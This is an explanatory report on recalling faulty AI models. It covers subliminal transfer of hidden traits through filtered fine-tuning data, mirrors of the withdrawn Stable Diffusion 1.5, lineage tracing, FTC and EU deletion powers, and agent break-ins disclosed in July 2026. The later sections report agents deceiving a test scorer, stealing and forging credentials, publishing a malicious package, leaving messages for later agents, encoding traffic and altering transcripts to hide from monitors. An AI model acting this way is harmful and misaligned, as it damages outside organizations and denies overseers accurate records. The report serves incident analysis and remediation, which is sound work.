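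A customer might try to clean such a file by deleting every example about medicines. That may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
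2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model often names the same favourite as its teacher. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when their bases differed, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to Nief and colleagues, those experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, the same kind of hosted fine-tune that a rollback would affect.

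*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of the base model and the training method. The teacher in every row below was Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to love cats.

| Student | Number sequences | Answers naming a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, full fine-tune | 25,800 | 3% |
| Same base, rank-1 adapter | 25,800 | 87% |
| Same base, adapters | 1,000,000 | 57–80% |
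| Llama-3.1-8B, adapters | 1,000,000 | a few percent |

Using a different base greatly weakened the effect but did not remove it, since Llama named a cat in none of 1,000 answers before training. Each of the million-sequence settings had only one training run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. The two experiments used different training settings, so comparisons are fair only within each pair.

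Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on adapters. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA, because it was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern across ranks but traced it to using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all of them. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. Full fine-tunes also picked up the preference when given enough data, which for cats was 500,000 sequences. The effect doesn't require an adapter, but an adapter makes it more likely with the amount of data a customer would typically use.

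The effect can also be hard to detect. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a rank-32 adapter, the student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. A host that tests customers' models with its own system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under the customer's prompt.

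### From animal preferences to faults

A fault in a deployed model may be more complicated than a harmless fondness for cats. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether other traits pass between models with the same base. In one experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another, they altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated in a chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

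In these two experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Customers who save a model's answers usually have only the text, which contains much less information. In the hardest test, the trait was the ability to imitate a small random neural network. The student learned part of this skill from probabilities, but only the answer format from text.

The experiment closest to a rollback tested whether text alone could transfer the ability to count letters. The researchers trained a model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. They then fine-tuned the original model, which had no counting training, on these answers. Its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they limited both models' adapters to the attention layers.

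The trained model in this experiment corresponds to a faulty release, and the original model to the restored version. If a provider made the faulty release by training the earlier version further, then a customer who retrains the earlier version on the release's answers repeats the researchers' procedure. The customer could bring back part of the fault even after removing every example that shows it. Feng and colleagues found that more unique examples strengthen the effect, so the risk is greater with large files. Marta's 300 sample answers are far fewer than the experiments used, and her problem is more obvious because some of the answers state the wrong refund rule.

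Using Heirloom's method to move an adapter during a rollback might also pass on hidden traits from the faulty model. The adapter's low rank, the closely related base and the training to match the faulty model's probabilities would all favour such transfer. The risk may be smaller because the method uses at most a few hundred inputs and, for film tags, passes on only 15 probabilities per film. Chen and colleagues did not test for hidden traits.

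Moving to an unrelated base model gives good protection when the training data are numbers, but less when they are ordinary text, because text can contain faint clues that any model can learn from. Earlier researchers had removed every visible reference to Catholicism from the answers of a teacher model that preferred it. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new answers and filtered them with a stronger model, students named Catholicism about half as often, so better filtering reduced the transfer but did not end it.

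Replacing the answers is safer than filtering them. As a control for the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had the original model answer the same 11,000 instructions and fine-tuned a student on its answers. The student scored 26.6%, about the same as without fine-tuning. A customer who has kept the questions could likewise have the restored model answer them again before retraining. Unless the file shows which answers the faulty version wrote, the customer would have to replace all of them, including those that people wrote or corrected by hand.

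## Withdrawn models and the models derived from them

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tunes can switch them off, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to roll back all existing copies of released weights. Regulators can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order does not give the developer access to other people's computers.

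### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 model that makes images from written descriptions. Runway ML, a New York company, offered it on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, until 29 August 2024. Runway itself removed the model, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

The model had been trained on parts of LAION-5B, an index of images on the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION withdrew it immediately and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. Models already trained on the old version did not change. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

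Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public. His question may have prompted the removal, but Runway did not say so.

Hugging Face could also have removed the model. Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, had once asked it to, calling Runway's release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the model as disputed in the thread *Report: Legal issue(s)* while it waited for a formal request, and closed the thread after Stability AI's lawyers withdrew their complaint.

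Exact copies of the model stayed available after Runway removed the original. Comfy-Org, which publishes image-generation software, uploaded one to Hugging Face as an archive. Its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Someone else later copied Comfy-Org's upload, and Hugging Face counted three downloads of that second copy in a month.

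Another mirror, hosted by a community account on Hugging Face, became much more popular. The account last updated it on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. In November 2025, the site showed 2.36 million beside it, apparently the downloads for one month. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 asked for access to the missing original, and another user recommended this mirror as having "the same content".

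The mirrors did not need Runway's permission, because the model's licence gives users an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute it, provided they respect certain limits on its use. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, from another mirror, keeps this licence and states that the mirror's account has no connection with Runway.

The removal did disrupt some software that looked up Runway's page whenever it loaded a related model. Nair, a developer of Hugging Face's Diffusers library, wrote that people who had saved Runway's files on their own computers would be unaffected. Others would get an error, so he suggested they take the settings from DreamShaper, another Stable Diffusion 1.5 model.

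Derived models did not change. Full fine-tunes worked without the original, and users of adapters could get the base from a mirror. On the page of Hyper-SD, a set of derived models from ByteDance, the user CaioXapelaum proposed replacing two lines in example code that named Runway's page (*Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, 2024). The proposal did not change ByteDance's weights.

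Many uploaders did not correct the link. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) counted 3,038 references on Hugging Face that still pointed to the deleted model. Even if every copy of the base file had been lost, the weights might have been recoverable, because they mention a method that can reconstruct a base model's weights from its fine-tunes.

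### How many derived models there are

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derived models. IBM's model has 18 direct children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, which are compressed versions that store each weight less precisely. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes.

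This family is small compared with some others. Horwitz and colleagues found about 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. Laufer and colleagues traced some model family trees through nearly 40 generations.

The repository has grown since then. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026. That total includes base models and models with no recorded relatives, as well as derived models. To connect related models, the researchers started with the parent tags and then searched other descriptions, because no single field was complete.

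Publishers can see only some of their models' descendants. Fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues, and copies on private computers do not appear there. If each of the 3,038 broken references came from a separate model, and about 30% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's derivatives named it as their parent, the total number of derivatives would be around 10,000. Both assumptions are rough, but publishers have little better information.

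Tags can also name the wrong parent. Comfy-Org's archive lists Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the parent of version 1.5. According to the model card, developers made 1.5 by training version 1.2 further, and 1.4 also came from 1.2, so the two are siblings. A recall of 1.4 and its descendants would wrongly include 1.5 if it relied on Comfy-Org's tag, and a recall of 1.2 and its descendants could miss 1.5.

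Derived language models tend to be more steps removed from a base model than derived computer vision models. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of computer vision models were one step from a base model, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps away. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

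### Finding a model's parent from its weights

Where a tag is missing, researchers can compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a model stays closer to its relatives than to unrelated models. The method of Horwitz and colleagues works in five steps:

1. Take a sample of 100 neurons (units of the network) from each model and measure the distance between every pair of models.
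2. Treat models at zero distance as duplicates.
3. Assume that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41% of those with documented relationships.
4. Use upload times to decide which of two related models came first. The parent was older in 99.73% of documented pairs.
5. Connect each model to a likely parent, using any parents its uploader has already named.

In tests on three model families with known relationships, the method identified the right parents for 78.9% of models in a Qwen family, 80.4% in a Llama family and 85.1% in a Stable Diffusion 2 family. An earlier method identified between 19.3% and 50.5%.

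These figures could understate or overstate how well a host could trace models in a recall, depending on where the withdrawn model sits in its family. If it is the original ancestor, the host only needs to know that a model belongs to the family, which is easier than finding its exact parent. If it is in the middle of the family, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 was, the host needs to get every link right. If the host has an 80% chance of getting each link right and errors are independent, it would reconstruct a five-link chain correctly only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

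Deletions make it harder to find the models derived from a withdrawn one. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the tree. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models on Hugging Face (4.8%) had been deleted. A publisher that withdraws a faulty model should therefore keep a copy of its weights so that others can compare suspected descendants with it.

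### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models because the companies had obtained training data improperly. Faulty answers were not the reason, but the orders are still useful for comparison, since a regulator dealing with a faulty model would also have to define which models to delete and who must delete them.

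Let R be all models that fit an order's description, and H all models held by the parties that it binds. The order can remove the models in both sets,

R ∩ H

and leaves those that fit the description but belong to someone else,

R \ H

The first such settlement, in 2021, required Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever, to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Biometric information here includes images of people's faces.

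The words "in whole or in part" make R large. Suppose Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on users' photos and later fine-tuned it on photos it had bought legally. The fine-tuned model would probably fit the description, because part of what it had learned came from the users' photos. The same would be true of a customer's fine-tune of the original model. But the deletion clause, as the law firm Weil quotes it, orders only Everalbum to delete anything, so the customer's model would be in R but not in H.

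Later FTC orders differ on whether a company must also seek deletion of copies held by others. The 2022 settlement with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo required them to destroy models they had developed with illegally collected data about children who used a weight-loss app. In its 2023 settlement over facial recognition in shops, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' images and the models made from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Those third parties are not themselves parties to the order.

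| Settlement | Models covered | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | developed wholly or partly with app users' biometric information | the deletion clause binds only Everalbum |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | developed with illegally collected children's data | the deletion duty falls on the companies themselves |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | developed with images from its facial-recognition system | Rite Aid must direct third parties to delete them |

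FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted in the Harvard JOLT Digest, called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction". In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the models and algorithms they had built with the data.

Deletion is hard for an outsider to verify. Everalbum has to meet reporting and compliance duties for 20 years, according to Weil. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that the company also had to file a compliance report after one year, which the FTC promised to make public. Such a report is the company's own account of the models it knows it deleted, and it cannot show that no former customer or employee has kept a copy.

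### The EU's power to withdraw or recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that applies to the model itself, whatever data went into it. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

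- measures to meet the provider's legal duties, such as documentation
- measures to reduce risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead.

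A provider that fails to comply with such a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction also presents these requests as a means of enforcement, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall separately for AI systems, and Article 93 uses the same words for models. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply, which is roughly what Runway did by removing its page. Recall aims to have systems already supplied returned, taken out of service or disabled. Because both definitions describe an aim rather than a result, a developer of an open-weight model might comply with a recall by contacting known users and asking hosts to remove copies, even if many copies remained in use.

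Giving a model away does not by itself exempt a company. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A volunteer who uploads an old model for hobbyists may fall outside that definition. Mirrors are also difficult to cover because the European Commission describes a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Someone who only uploads another company's file has not developed it.

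### Does an EU request bind a company that modified the model?

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original took, it uses a fixed threshold instead.

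Ordinary fine-tunes are far below this line. Suppose Marta, the tour operator, had built her enquiry bot on a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that would be

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of it is 2.4 × 10²³. Marta's 300 sample answers contain about 45,000 tokens, so one pass through them takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. She would have to use about 100 million times as much computing power to become a provider.

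If the Commission then asked the developer to recall the model, Article 93 would not oblige Marta to do anything. The request would go to the developer, and the Commission could not send her a separate one because she is not a provider covered by that article. National authorities have other powers over AI systems that present a risk, but they would have to examine her bot as a system rather than as one of thousands of copies of a recalled model.

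A company above the threshold, by contrast, is the provider of its own modified model, so the Commission can send it a separate request. The request to the original developer still does not bind it. If a fault spread from one base model to the models of five such companies, the Commission would therefore need to send six requests, and it might first have to establish that each modified model had inherited the fault.

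This reading follows the wording of the Act and the guidelines. A developer's contract could go further by requiring customers to stop using a model after a recall.

### Named parties, hosts and everyone else

The case for such orders is strongest when one company holds most of the models. If OpenAI had to delete a base model and every fine-tune that customers had trained through its service, nearly all of these models would be on machines that OpenAI controls, so R \ H, in the notation above, would be almost empty. Customers might still have saved the models' answers, but they could not keep the models running.

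Orders concerning open-weight models can be carried out through the sites that host them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from platforms such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although determined ones can still find copies elsewhere. A host can also search for copies more thoroughly than a publisher can. Hugging Face, for example, could find every exact copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its site by comparing hashes, without relying on tags. Fine-tunes and copies converted to another number format have different hashes, so the host would need to compare weights to find them.

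The community mirror's download count of 2.36 million suggests that Runway's removal did little to reduce use of the model. It also suggests that much of this use depended on one page, which Hugging Face could have taken down. Runway's removal was its own decision, so it does not show what an order to Hugging Face would have achieved.

Critics of such orders can argue that when only one host bans models, users can move them to another. Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. An order to Civitai would probably have had the same effect unless it also covered the next host.

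Contracts are an unreliable substitute because licence terms often change as people pass models on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the two models had different licences in 15% of them. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares a derived model to include the same agreement. When the licence changed in Gemma's descendants, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that requirement. If a publisher had put a recall clause in the original licence, someone who downloaded one of these descendants might never have seen it.

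## What agents left in outside systems in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents disclosed in July 2026

Withdrawing a model does not stop downloaded copies from running or undo what its agents did in other companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model repository, while working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, carried out the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 700 agents in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic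 scorer worked so they could deceive it. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. An internal research model broke into a third organization's web application. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access.

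### What withdrawing the model changed

OpenAI had never intended to release the research model, so there was no public version to roll back, and it withdrew the model instead. In a statement of 21 July, updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) writes that it deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company had shut down all work with this family of models and locked away the weights by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint that it had since found.

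OpenAI removed the faulty weights θ′ and the derived models F′, but not the external state E′. The last recorded action at Hugging Face was ten days before the shutdown, so withdrawing the model could only prevent further attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers. OpenAI argues that the customer version has safeguards the tested version lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its production instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test. OpenAI relied on changing the instructions and control logic and kept the same weights.

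Files that agents leave behind can also help a different model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model searched a cache in OpenAI's package service, which supplies software to agents. They found a signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging access tokens, all left there by earlier agents. They used these to make themselves administrators of the service. Withdrawing only the first model before 19 July would not have prevented this. The cache belonged to OpenAI, but a later model could just as well use files left on another company's server.

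OpenAI had already tried cleaning up without withdrawing the model. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the package service since May, and their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI then deleted the messages and brought a rebuilt service online, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Two days later, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the old board was in use, so the model may have learned during training to leave messages for other agents.

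NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints* relays a Reuters report in which three unnamed people alleged that an OpenAI agent had left notes for later versions on how to escape their restrictions.

### Who removed what

The issuer of a credential can revoke it, a website can delete an account or package that an agent left there, and the owner of a machine that an agent altered can repair it. But nobody can take back data that someone else has already read.

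| Kind | Leftover | Who dealt with it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable | credentials for Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | affected ones it had identified: by 16 July |
| Revocable | credentials from the organizations in Anthropic's tests | the organizations, with Anthropic's help | after 27 July |
| Deletable | files in an account at "Organization 1", a storage service | OpenAI began a process to preserve and remove them | 19–20 July |
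| Deletable | material on public paste and request-capture sites | OpenAI names nobody | no date given |
| Deletable | malicious package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic security systems | after about an hour |
| Deletable | email address and PyPI account | Anthropic names nobody | no date given |
| Repairable | Hugging Face's production machines | Hugging Face | by 16 July |
| Repairable | a customer's program on Modal, a cloud service | OpenAI names nobody | no date given |
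| Repairable | 15 systems that ran the PyPI package | Anthropic is working with the owner of one | after 27 July |
| Not recoverable | datasets, source code and database contents | nobody can | – |

OpenAI removed the files from Organization 1, but Hugging Face and PyPI did most of the documented clean-up outside OpenAI's own systems. Neither needed to identify the model responsible. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it did not yet know which model had powered the attack.

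### Credentials

Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, including those on message boards and public websites, so the issuer needs to know which credentials the agents took but not where the copies are. Revocation does not undo anything the agents already did with a credential.

The agents took many kinds of credentials from Hugging Face, including ones for cloud services and databases, a key to its private network, a key to its source code, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They had also found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset. Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials, but a key for another company's service stops working only when that company cancels it.

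The order of events from 13 to 20 July shows how little of this depended on OpenAI:

- **13 July:** The agents' last recorded action took place at 14:14 UTC, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing others as a precaution, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.
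- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the package service.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and the two companies realized that they were investigating the same attack.

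The accounts differ slightly on the last point. Willison, summarizing a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI asked about. In its technical report, OpenAI says only that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face may have included the others in its precautionary replacement, but OpenAI does not say so.

Finding every stolen credential was difficult because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators found once they reproduced the agents' encoding key. A company that relied on the simple search would have left the rest in use. Replacing every credential an intruder could have reached avoids this problem, but it means changing many that nobody stole.

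Some of the stolen keys could create new credentials. Hugging Face's systems accept an access token if it has a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret signing key can make. The agents took such a key and signed their own tokens. Cancelling one forged token would not have helped, because the agents could have made another within seconds. The owner has to replace the signing key, which invalidates all the forged tokens but also requires new tokens for legitimate programs.

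Revoking credentials can also leave existing access in place. The agents used a key to connect a program they had taken over on Modal to Hugging Face's private network. Cancelling such a key prevents new machines from joining, but a machine that has already joined may stay connected until an administrator removes it.

All three incidents in Anthropic's tests involved stolen credentials. Mythos 5's package sent a security company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude then used them to reach more of that company's systems. By 30 July, Anthropic was helping two of the three organizations with repairs but had not managed to reach the third, so that organization's stolen credentials might still have worked.

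### Accounts, packages and public files

Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its package, and an email address to open the account. It registered an address with a free email provider that did not ask for a phone number, opened the PyPI account, and uploaded the package. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package about an hour later. Anthropic does not say whether anyone closed the PyPI account or the email address. If they are still open, anyone with the passwords could use them, for example to publish another package.

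Removing the package prevented further downloads, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page likewise did not affect copies already downloaded, though a malicious package can do its damage within seconds of installation.

OpenAI said its agents used four accounts on four outside services during the attack. They used one to relay traffic and prepare files, and another to store data. They only read the contents of the other two, which played no part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found the credentials for these accounts exposed in public places. OpenAI said it was notifying the services, but the account owners may also have needed to change their passwords and check their files.

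The agents also used other public websites without taking over an account. According to noze, they sent commands and collected results through more than a hundred single-use addresses on a request-capture service, a site that records whatever a program sends to it. They also put material on sites for sharing text and files. Some of these pages may have expired, and others may still be online. The agents had encrypted some of the stolen material, so reading it would require the key.

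Deleting such files immediately can destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the contents of the Organization 1 account before removing them, and found the Hugging Face credentials among these files. If it had emptied the account without saving its contents, it might have taken longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face also recovered agents' logs from an outside machine and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

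OpenAI's agents had also left material on Hugging Face before July. On 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used exposed user tokens to create a private dataset and two small programs that relayed web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these to the July attack. It does not say whether anyone has removed them.

### Altered machines

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. An intruder with full control can change any file, including the records of what changed, so undoing the known changes one by one is risky. Hugging Face instead rebuilt the compromised machines, which is the equivalent of a weight rollback, and closed the flaws the agents had used to get in.

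The agents also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. They modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the main code. Someone, whom OpenAI does not identify, closed the pull request and deleted the branch before any merge. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes in the code and that its published packages still had the expected hashes. Hugging Face could rule out tampering with the packages because it knew what they should contain.

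Responsibility was less clear for the customer's program on Modal that the agents had used as a base. *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) reports Modal's statement that the customer's code had a vulnerability and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. If so, Modal has nothing to repair, and the customer has to rebuild the program and fix the flaw. The customer can also judge better than OpenAI or Modal which files belong there.

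OpenAI had full control of the machines in its own research environment and could act much faster. In the first hours of 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and it disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. It then rebuilt the affected systems.

Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems, but Anthropic describes the consequences for only one, the security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Some of the other 14 may also have been scanners, and a company that wipes its scanner after each check would have nothing left to repair. Anyone who ran the package on an ordinary computer would need to find out what it did there.

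### Data already read

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of search queries. OpenAI adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file.

Copies of that file multiplied quickly. One agent downloaded it to the program on Modal, and another later brought a copy into OpenAI's research environment. Other agents split a smaller private archive into five encrypted parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI can delete the copies it holds, although it does not say whether it has. Even if it has, Hugging Face would have to trust that no other copies exist.

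In a passage about one internal database, noze writes that Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk extraction. In its timeline, OpenAI describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment, including the full change history of one code repository. These statements concern different systems, so both can be true.

The owner of stolen data can sometimes limit its value. A benchmark's developers can write new questions if the old solutions have leaked, and a company can fix weaknesses that its stolen source code reveals. These steps offset part of the harm but do not make the data secret again. There may be no similar remedy for the several hundred database rows in Anthropic's first incident, especially if they concern people.

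### How long the leftovers went unnoticed

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems and seven days after their last recorded action there. Its own tools had given earlier warnings. On 27 June, one detected agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They took it offline and allowed hacking tests to resume two days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

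Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, using software that looks for suspicious patterns in its logs. But noze reports that several security tools had produced signals before anyone combined them. The agents took their first production credentials on 11 July, and by 16 July Hugging Face had revoked the ones it knew about. If it had waited for OpenAI's message, those credentials could have worked for another four days.

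Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI. It began reviewing its tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. The review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organization. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not notify the organizations until 27 July, so the longest delay was between 88 and 117 days. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything. Stolen credentials could have remained valid for about three months unless the organization changed them during that time.

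PyPI's automatic check removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, long before Anthropic knew about it. The check could not alert the security company to the theft of its credentials, which the company learned about only after Anthropic had read Claude's transcripts.

### What the companies claim and what outsiders could check

Both companies consider the damage limited. OpenAI said in July that it had found no other activity as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and no evidence of wider effects on the four outside services or their other accounts. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. Anthropic calls its cases isolated and attributes them more to faulty test setups than to the models' alignment. It also says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what the company wants.

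These conclusions depend largely on the companies' own records. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Hugging Face could compare the agents' recovered logs with its own platform logs, which makes its account more credible. But noze notes that Hugging Face's timeline is the victim's own report and that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it.

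METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the OpenAI agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI provided about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

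Their review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned repairs or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their review can therefore support the account of what agents did in those days, but not the claim that OpenAI has found and removed everything the agents left.

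The transcripts may be incomplete. Some agents tried to deceive the scorer by disguising commands so that the transcript showed different ones. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. If that is right, OpenAI can use those logs to correct the transcripts. Other companies' records provide a further check, but only for services that kept them.

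No outside review of Anthropic's incidents was available when the company published its account on 30 July. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all transcripts. It promised to publish a lightly edited transcript of the PyPI incident but withheld the others to protect the affected organizations.

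## Restoring an agent and undoing its actions in outside systems

After the July 2026 incidents, companies revoked credentials and rebuilt machines one by one. Agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, offer a faster remedy when a run goes wrong. They save agent checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's working state, and can restart the agent from an earlier one. An operator might also do this after a weight rollback, so that the restored model does not build on the faulty model's work. But restoring a checkpoint does not undo the agent's actions in outside systems, and the agent may repeat actions it no longer has a record of.

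### Paying the same bill twice

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $100 and crashes while fetching the receipt, and the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the payment.

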